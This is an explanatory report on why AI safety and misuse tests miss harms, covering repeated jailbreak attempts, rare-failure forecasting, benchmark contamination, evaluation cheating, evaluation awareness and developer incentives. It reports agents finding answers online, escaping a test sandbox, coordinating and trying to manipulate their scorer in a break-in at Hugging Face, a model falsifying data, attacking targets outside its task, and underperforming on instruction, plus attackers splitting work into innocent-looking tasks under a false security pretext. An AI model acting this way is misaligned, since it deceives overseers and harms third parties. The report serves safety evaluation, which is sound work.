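Even a tester who gets a model's best performance on every task can miss a harmful use, because a test covers only a small part of what people will ask for. Safety test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while the most popular models answer billions a day. Some failures are too rare to show up in a small sample, and others involve requests that nobody thought to include.

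### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a model's safeguards fail on a fraction p of harmful requests, and a tester samples n harmful requests at random. The safeguards have a 1 − p chance of working on each request, so the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the safeguards fail on one request in 1,000, a test of 1,000 requests will find no failures about 37% of the time.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. The limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, in drug safety, the rule gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in a trial.

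After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If people sent 10 million similar requests after release, that rate would mean 30,000 failures. The real number could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000. To lower the limit to ten failures, the tester would need 3 million tests without a failure.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. The same question applies to the AI judges that score many safety tests. If a judge catches only half of the harmful answers and finds none in 1,000 requests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60,000 failures in 10 million requests.

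### What happens when people keep trying

Even 60,000 may be optimistic, because attackers search for requests that work rather than choosing them at random, and they sometimes share what they find. If one person discovers a jailbreak that works on many requests, the failure rate for everyone who copies it could be close to 100%, whatever the average was in the test.

Repeated attempts help an attacker get past safeguards, just as they raise a model's score on a capability evaluation. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When safeguards fail on 0.3% of attempts, an attacker has about a 3% chance of success in ten attempts, 26% in 100, and 95% in 1,000.

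Real attempts may not be independent. An average failure rate of 0.3% could mean that every request has a 0.3% chance of working, or that three requests in every 1,000 always work and the rest never do. Someone who repeats one request 1,000 times would probably succeed in the first case but almost certainly fail in the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats an attacker who keeps working on one harmful request separately from one who tries a new request each time.

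There is evidence that many refused requests would eventually work if repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. For each request, they compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
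|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who took one answer per request would have found all of these models except Llama-3.2-1B almost equally safe. Small changes in wording also mattered. The researchers had another model reword the requests without trying to get around the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Qwen's chance of a harmful answer from about 0.02% to 45%. Leading models have stronger safeguards than these small ones, so the percentages probably don't apply to them. But any model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same request on the next try.

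OpenAI accounts for this in one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. Automated attackers talk with the model over several turns and change their approach in response to its answers. OpenAI then reports the model's success rate for different numbers of allowed attempts, where success means giving no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure. The test leaves out the filters that OpenAI adds in production, so an ordinary user would face further obstacles.

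A failure rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts. In OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. Its failure rate was also 8.5% in a test by the security company Gray Swan, which hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. But in Gray Swan's test, the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have had about a 0.6% chance of success. An attacker with 15 independent attempts at 8.5% each would succeed at least once about 74% of the time.

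An attacker may run out of accounts before finding a request that works, because OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that repeatedly asks for dangerous help. One success may also not be enough. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer in biology because it thinks someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated advice tailored to their problems. Neither obstacle applies to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because they can retry as often as they like without anyone noticing.

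Testers can respond by searching for weaknesses themselves. OpenAI's red-teamers had an advantage over outside attackers because they could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Searches like these are more relevant to a determined attacker than a random sample would be, but there is no equivalent of the rule of three for calculating an upper limit on the risk when a search finds nothing.

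### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A single refusal looks the same whether the model had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of giving a harmful answer. A tester can learn more by measuring that chance, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the request's "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use it to forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more requests than the tester tried.

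Their method uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request among n, the theory suggests that −log(−log p) rises in a roughly straight line as log n increases. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test, then extend it to estimate p for a larger n.

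The formula is easier to follow with p as a power of ten. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same fraction, which is two-thirds in this invented example:

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces harm | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 (1 in 1,000,000) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 (1 in 10,000) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 (about 1 in 460) | Forecast |
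| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 (about 1 in 60) | Forecast |

At 1,000 requests, a tester who looked only at the answers would probably have seen nothing wrong.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small groups of these requests to forecast the results for much larger groups, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of group sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

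With a factor-of-ten error, a forecast of 100 failures could mean 10 or 1,000, which is a wide margin for a release decision. The forecast is still more useful than a clean test result, which doesn't show whether any particular request is close to failing.

The experiment was also easier than forecasting real misuse. The same model wrote the requests in the small and large groups, and nobody changed their approach after a refusal. The larger groups were at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, whereas going from 1,000 tests to 10 million real requests is a 10,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little computation, but that misses all the other ways a model could give the same information.

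Angell and colleagues have since found a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With this technique, called importance sampling, they could estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The technique requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but an outside tester may not.

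They also used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, so this result provides much less evidence about forecasting at scale than Jones and colleagues' experiment does.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates individual rare events more precisely, which could improve forecasts like these. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that testers can forecast their worst failures from a small set of tasks.

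### Random samples and hard samples

The rule of three and these forecasting methods work best when the test requests resemble the ones people will send. Developers can draw realistic requests from their users' conversations with earlier models, but what they can learn depends on how they choose those requests.

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use difficult examples from real conversations, including cases that its existing models weren't handling well. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so a model that fails on 5% of these examples won't necessarily fail in 5% of ordinary conversations. These examples are useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a new model still has them.

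Building a test from examples that an old model got wrong can also make a new model look better than it should. The old model starts at a disadvantage, while the new one may fail on different examples that aren't in the set. The same problem affects OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated attackers had written the requests to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI says that those models' lower scores were therefore expected. The gap of more than 30 points probably overstates the difference, though Astra may well be much harder to jailbreak.

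A random sample of conversations is better for estimating how often something happens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such a sample to predict a new model's behaviour. The researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove the final answer from each, and have the new model write a replacement. An AI judge then counts the harmful or dishonest answers. After release, the researchers use the same judge on real conversations with the new model to check the prediction.

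They compared these predictions with ones based on OpenAI's hard examples across three model releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from the random sample had the right direction in 12 of those cases, compared with seven for the hard examples. The table shows some of the results for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

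| Type of harmful content | Failures on hard examples | Real rate per 100,000 answers | Rate predicted for GPT-5.4 from the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 | 12.0 |

On the hard examples, GPT-5.4 seemed to have stopped helping with non-violent wrongdoing altogether, but in real use the rate of such help barely fell. The hard examples also did not show the increase in extremist content. The random sample did, although it greatly underestimated its size, and the numbers involved were small.

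For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that their predictions from the random sample were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their method did better where rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Its worst prediction, for a kind of dishonesty about web searches, was too low by a factor of 21. That error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product.

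The main weakness of a random sample for studying catastrophic misuse is that it contains so few examples. If one conversation in a million involved a serious attempt to build a weapon, a sample of 700,000 would have about a 50% chance of containing none. OpenAI's sample also left out temporary chats, conversations with attachments, business accounts, people who had opted out of having their data used, and the programming interface that lets software send requests to a model automatically. Someone planning a crime might well prefer some of these. Developers therefore still need a hard sample to see how a model responds to dangerous requests, even though it can't show how often people will make them.

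### What test sets leave out

A large test set can contain very few examples of a particular kind of use. Suppose that 50 of a tester's 1,000 requests are in Indonesian, and the model refuses all 1,000. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate at which the model complies is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, overall, but 3/50, or 6%, for Indonesian. If none of the requests are in Indonesian, the test gives no limit for that language. The tester would need evidence to assume that the safeguards work equally well in every language.

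A test can also miss harmful uses because it covers only some of the kinds of people who might misuse a model. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or describe them inconsistently. He suggests describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Even three levels for each would give 729 combinations. Many would be unrealistic or too similar to need separate tests, but listing them would show how few a developer had covered. The Boston laboratory trial, for instance, covered only novices.

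Long conversations are harder to sample than single requests, because each answer affects what the person asks next. OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence include conversations that reveal a harmful intention only when read as a whole. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the last answer in each conversation, and found that simulating several turns didn't improve their predictions much. This suggests that their method works for average behaviour in ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show what a patient attacker could achieve over a hundred messages.

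Tool use makes replaying a conversation even harder. If the original model searched files and ran programs, the new model may try different commands, and the tester needs to know what those commands would have returned. Running an untested model on the real systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services. Another AI model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. However, these were coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, and an attack on an unfamiliar network would probably be harder to simulate.

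A test of individual requests can also miss harm that comes from combining them. For example, OpenAI's cyber threat model includes a user who combines permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful operation. A model could handle each request correctly under its rules and still help with the operation. To detect this, the tester would have to test whole operations instead of adding more single requests, and check whether the developer's monitoring could connect the separate parts.

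### Comparing tests with real misuse

Developers can check their choice of scenarios against the misuse they discover after release. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese government had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model that it was working for a security company on defensive tests. A test made up of single, openly harmful requests would have given little warning of this attack, which combined tool use with harmless-looking requests over a long operation. A test on a simulated network could have shown that the model was able to carry out such an attack, but not whether the safeguards would have detected it.

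Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The model helped decide what to steal and how much to ask for, and it wrote the threats. Cyber tests concentrate on breaking in, but the model also helped after the break-in, and some of that work required no hacking skill. A developer that measured only hacking could underestimate how much time the model would save such a criminal.

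Real cases can also go directly into later tests. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor partly on conversations that its investigators have found and want the monitor to catch. It adds invented examples of dangerous behaviour that it hasn't yet seen in real use. Without those, the test would cover only misuse that OpenAI had already noticed.

Known cases are a biased sample of misuse because they come from services that a company can monitor and from attackers conspicuous enough for it to notice. They mostly leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers and people who successfully hid what they were doing. Nobody knows how many attempts went undetected, so a developer can't apply the rule of three to a year without a known biological attack. The absence of known cases is some evidence that such attacks aren't common, but a new model could enable an attack that nobody could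 have carried out with the old one.

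## How can leaked answers, shortcuts or the model itself distort a score?

A tester can choose the right tasks, give the model plenty of time and still get a misleading score. A model may reach the right answer without the skill that the test should measure, or it may fail a task that it could have completed. The causes push results in different directions:

| Cause | What happens | Usual effect |
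|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw the task, or something close to it, in training | Ability looks higher |
| Shortcut | The test contains a clue that replaces some of the skill | Ability looks higher |
| Cheating | An agent finds the answer, or satisfies the scorer, without doing the task | Ability looks higher |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms | Ability looks lower |
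| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises a probable test and behaves differently | Safeguards look stronger |

An inflated capability score can produce a false positive. Sandbagging and evaluation awareness are more dangerous because they can produce false negatives.

### Answers the model has seen before

Much of a model's training data comes from the public internet, so a test built from published material may partly measure what the model remembers. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it.

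GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated. OpenAI gives an example in which Astra failed to write a working exploit for the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that one to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full credit to any attempt that runs the model's own code, so the task counted as solved.

The score therefore probably overstates how well Astra can turn an unfamiliar flaw into an attack. It is less misleading about the danger to computers without the latest patches, because attacks using remembered flaws still work on those. But a criminal could look up a well-known flaw without Astra's help, so Astra may add little by remembering it.

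The 20 flaws in OpenAI's replacement test became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends). Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, so memorized answers can't explain its whole lead. The two zero-days it used are even better evidence of skill, because nobody had published them. But the next model's training data may well include all 20 flaws, and OpenAI would then have to collect new ones.

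Another solution is to keep the material private. SRE-Bench uses 262 compiled programs, all derived from 19 privately developed ones, so Astra's nearly perfect score is unlikely to result from contamination. However, many of the programs are variants of one another, so they provide narrower evidence than 262 unrelated programs would.

### Clues in the test itself

A test can also reveal information about the answer by accident. In the retired protein-binding test on which Astra scored 0%, OpenAI deliberately withheld the fact that only one of the five proteins would bind. But an identifier in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true", and some interim versions of Astra inferred from it that only one answer was right.

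The clue didn't reveal which protein was right, but a model that knows to pick exactly one can score 20% by guessing, compared with the test's indicative threshold of 30%. The clue doesn't seem to have helped the versions that scored 0%, but it could have helped an earlier version. A developer comparing them might then have concluded that the model had become worse at biochemistry during training.

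OpenAI discovered the problem by reading records of the models' work, which a tester looking only at scores would have had no reason to do. Testers can also remove suspected shortcuts and see whether the score falls, as SecureBio did when it revised its Virology Capabilities Test. Astra scored nearly the same on both versions, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the shortcuts SecureBio removed, though it may have used others that SecureBio hasn't noticed.

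### Agents that look up the answer

An agent with internet access can find an answer that wasn't in its training data, so building a test from recent material doesn't solve the problem of leaked answers. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a review of cheating in the centre's own tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the tester implemented it. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the model "meant" to cheat, because the score is invalid either way.

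CAISI built an AI tool to search its records of past tests for cheating, and people checked the successful cases it found. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, and competitors had posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer on the internet, and one in which o3 did. It found no such cases among the other models it checked. CAISI had also accidentally left the answer to one puzzle in a file that agents could open, and some agents found it.

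| Test | How models cheated | Runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the automatic checks without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacking known flaws) | Disabled the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

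Cheating at these low rates would barely change an average score. It matters more when a tester counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. One answer found online could then add 2.5 percentage points to a score on Cybench, which has only 40 puzzles. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so the results for those tasks may be badly wrong even if the rest are sound. Cheating could also exaggerate progress, since the two models that found Cybench answers online were among the newer and more capable ones.

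Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one part of the review tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle without solving it, and none guessed correctly. As models improve, more of these attempts may succeed.

Some of the excluded successes are still useful evidence, because a criminal could also disable a server by an unintended route. But a model that finds a puzzle's answer in an online competition write-up has shown very little about whether it could break into a hospital's network, because no write-up would contain that network's password.

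CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI to review the records of test runs and having people check what it flags. CAISI found that its reviewing models were more reliable when given the intended solution, and it combined results from several models to reduce mistakes. CAISI has since contributed to a paper with UK AISI and others on how to build such tools, described in CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

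CAISI also runs its coding tests offline. In its cyber tests, agents can install software but visit only approved websites. These limits prevent some cheating but make the tests less realistic.

Unclear rules can distort a comparison too. CAISI had told models not to look up any additional information about the flaws in CVE-Bench, but it considered downloading the source code reasonable, since a human researcher would do the same. A model that followed the rule strictly was at a disadvantage against one that ignored it. The new instructions allow the download, forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made exploits, and require the model to use the intended flaw. Unless such rules are enforced, the test partly measures how well a model follows instructions. CAISI recommends discarding runs that break the rules or marking them as failures.

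Two testers can also run the same test under different rules without realising it. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators hadn't, and it discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' published records. CAISI suggests that test creators should specify what agents may use.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also began with agents looking for answers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents that got stuck escaped their isolated environment, shared information with one another and searched for solutions elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took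 part. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident (METR, 2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, compared it to students stealing an answer key. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The agents kept working together after finding the answers, and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

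This extra work didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents expected the scorer to make a further check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Many already had the correct answer but continued for days.

The hardest tasks seem to have made the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A tester could remove every task that no model has solved, but the test would then become saturated sooner.

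OpenAI is training its models to stop, or to ask for clarification, when a task seems broken or impossible. This should make testing safer, but a model that stops too readily may fail tasks it could have solved, as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done on ExploitGym when it gave up early.

OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run. It also monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It didn't monitor the tests involved in the incident. When OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

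A stolen solution doesn't show that a model could have solved the task itself, so the affected ExploitGym scores are unreliable. But the break-in is strong evidence of the kind of ability ExploitGym is supposed to measure, because the agents found unknown flaws in real systems and combined them into a working attack. A tester who only deleted the invalid runs would correct the score but lose this evidence, which is the most important result.

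### Models that recognise a test

Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, as people often do when they are watched. OpenAI had Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examine Astra in six simulated environments. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

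Astra rarely misbehaved. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it thought Astra showed too much evaluation awareness for the low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

These were alignment tests, which look for things a model does without being asked. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) also presents evaluation awareness mainly as a problem for tests of deception and loss of control. How much this concern applies to misuse tests depends on what the tester is measuring.

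Recognising a test does little to undermine a model's success in a capability evaluation. It doesn't give the model the ability to write a working exploit, so if the model writes one without cheating, the result stands. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly. It might also look for weaknesses in the scoring. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which models reason about how they will be graded much like contaminated tests.

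The concern applies more directly to safeguard evaluations, because a model that recognises a test may refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied this by sending 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety. If real users' requests seldom look like safety tests, a model could refuse much more often in a test than in use.

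Awareness may not have caused the whole difference. The most obviously harmful requests may be the most likely both to look like a test and to be refused. The researchers had also chosen the 55 requests because they produced the most awareness. To look for a causal effect, they inserted a sentence about being tested into the model's reasoning. The refusal rate differed by 21.9 percentage points depending on whether the sentence described a test of following complex instructions or a test of refusing. The paper is inconsistent about which sentence led to more refusals, so the experiment is better evidence that the kind of test matters than of the direction of the effect.

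A tester might try to solve the problem by suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, then measuring how often it refuses. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found a complication with this approach in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the 5,000 neurons (individual units of the model's network) whose activity differed most when the model was writing that it was being tested, and held them at their average level for the rest of its reasoning.

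With this change, the models almost stopped mentioning tests. One of them, QwQ-32B, also refused less often, even in runs where it wouldn't have mentioned a test without the change. The drop in mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. A tester who saw refusals drop after suppressing awareness might conclude that the model had refused only because it recognised a test, when the change itself had weakened the safeguard.

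Testers also have no standard way to correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing this awareness affected behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. Counting such statements may also miss much of the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

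A model that suspects it is being tested can even look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test overstates the danger. But UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. A model's remark that a situation looks fake is therefore a poor reason to dismiss its actions.

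A tester can at least check whether a conclusion depends on the runs in which the model mentioned a test. OpenAI did this when it replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actions received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol's. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra's received about 57% fewer. Stated awareness of a test therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although unstated awareness still could. Safeguard evaluations could run the same check by reporting the refusal rate separately for runs with and without any mention of a test.

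Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for safeguards that don't depend on the model's decisions. A filter that scans requests for dangerous content should treat the same text the same way during a test and after release. Evaluation awareness is a bigger concern for a developer that relies mostly on the model's own refusals.

### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when told to, and that the company's monitors couldn't reliably detect this. This isn't evidence that Astra underperformed in OpenAI's other tests, where nobody had told it to.

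Other experiments have given models a reason to do badly instead of telling them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their release. This is closer to unprompted sandbagging, but the researchers still supplied the motive. An ordinary capability evaluation wouldn't mention such consequences, though a model might have learned about them in training.

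Sandbagging matters for misuse only if an attacker could get more from the model than the tester did, so a model that held back from everyone would give an attacker no more help than the test suggested. The danger is that a model holds back only when it recognises a test, because its low score would reassure the developer while an attacker could still use its full ability. Testing a helpful-only version doesn't rule this out, since a model can agree to a task and still deliberately do it badly.

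## How can a developer's own choices tilt the result, and what can outside testers check?

A company testing its own model has a financial motive to welcome a low score on a misuse test, because safeguards cost money and a delayed model earns nothing. The company also picks most of the tests, sets the indicative thresholds, interprets the scores and decides what to publish. It could make a dangerous model look safe through a series of defensible choices, without saying anything false.

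### The choices a developer controls

Even a developer acting in good faith has to choose a threshold, and that choice can change the result. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert's score, 31%, rather than the experts' average of about 22%. A model that scored 25% would fall below the threshold despite beating the average virologist. Both standards are reasonable, but a developer that wanted to release the model would prefer 31%.

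Deciding when to stop testing can matter just as much. Suppose a model's ability is exactly at the threshold, so its score lands above the threshold by chance in half of all runs. If the developer accepts every low score but repeats the test after a high one and reports the second result, it will report a crossing only a quarter of the time. All of its published scores are real, and it may have a good reason for each repeat, since testers who look for mistakes often find them. But looking for mistakes only after an alarming result biases the reported scores downward.

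The table compares what a developer could do with what OpenAI reports having done with GPT-6 Astra.

| Choice | How it could favour release | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Test only a version that refuses, and treat refusals as inability | Also ran a helpful-only version on its three new biology tests, and reported the better score |
| Tests kept | Drop a test once models start to look dangerous on it | Retired two biology tests on which Astra looked safe, and published the scores |
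| Indicative threshold | Set it slightly above the expected score | Set three new thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts |
| Elicitation | Allow little time and only basic tools | Gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and a total of 41 hours to attack a browser |
| When testing stops | Recheck alarming results and accept reassuring ones | Had Astra adapt its browser attack after finding that the target lacked some protections |
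| What to publish | Leave out the conditions that produced the highest scores | Published many scores and methods, but only a summary of its internal safeguards report |

The middle column shows what the incentives permit, and it isn't evidence that any company has done these things.

### Did OpenAI tilt the result for Astra?

Retiring the two biology tests didn't make Astra look safer, because it had scored far below the threshold on both. It scored 0% on the protein-binding test. On the DNA-design test, its designs had to beat those of a freely available program 90% of the time, and they did so 11% of the time. OpenAI had also started working on replacements before it tested Astra.

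Some of OpenAI's other changes made Astra look more dangerous. A small change to ExploitBench's scoring slightly raised the results, and the extra AI grader for SEC-Bench Pro removed an artificial limit on scores. A company trying to keep its cyber scores low would have had little reason to make either change.

The new biology thresholds are harder to judge. OpenAI's framework calls for indicative thresholds to be set in advance, but the system card doesn't say when these were set. If OpenAI chose them after seeing Astra's scores, it could have placed them just out of reach, though the scores don't suggest that it did. Astra scored a third below the threshold on the protein-function test and 40% below on the test of how viruses enter cells. It came closest, at 12% below, on a test about the shell of a gene-therapy virus, which OpenAI had already used for earlier models. A small adjustment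 to the thresholds therefore wouldn't have changed the verdict on the new tests, but this doesn't show that the thresholds are in the right place.

The Critical rating for cyber is the best evidence that OpenAI's process can produce an unwelcome result. The resulting pauses and stricter controls were a real burden on OpenAI, although the Hugging Face break-in also contributed to them. However, the company released Astra just two days after confirming the rating. The rating may also have had commercial value, since customers could read it as a sign that Astra was extremely capable.

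A working attack on a real browser would also have been hard to explain away. A developer has more freedom when the evidence is borderline, as it was for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. Sol scored 79.2% on the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, about half a question short of the 80% threshold. It was above the threshold on two of the other three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology anyway. OpenAI could have cited the two tests on which Sol fell short to argue for a lower rating, without misreporting anything.

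### When does changing a test move the goalposts?

Developers have to change their tests because models score near the maximum on some, the answers to others leak, and faults such as the accidental clue in the protein-binding test may show up only when the test is used. A rule against changing tests would force developers to keep using ones they knew were broken. Thresholds may need to change too, for instance if a laboratory trial showed that models above the current threshold gave novices no useful help.

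The company with the most to gain from changing a test or its threshold also decides when to change it. A new test has no track record, and its threshold may rest on more guesswork than the old one. OpenAI expects to revise the methods and thresholds of its new biology tests as it learns more. If every model faced a different test with a different threshold, nobody outside the company could tell whether the models had stayed safe or the standard had changed.

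OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, two of its four tests for High biological ability. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one of two tests instead of three of four. The evidence for a High rating would look much weaker, even though Astra's ability would be the same.

A developer can avoid this by continuing to count a test as passed after retiring it for being too easy. OpenAI has effectively done this in cybersecurity, where it retired the tests for High ability and went on to test for Critical. Running the old and new tests together for one release also helps. OpenAI published scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both sets of biology tests, so readers can see that replacing the tests didn't change the verdict. Readers still have to trust that OpenAI ran the tests properly, which is one reason to involve outside testers.

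### The fault that SecureBio found

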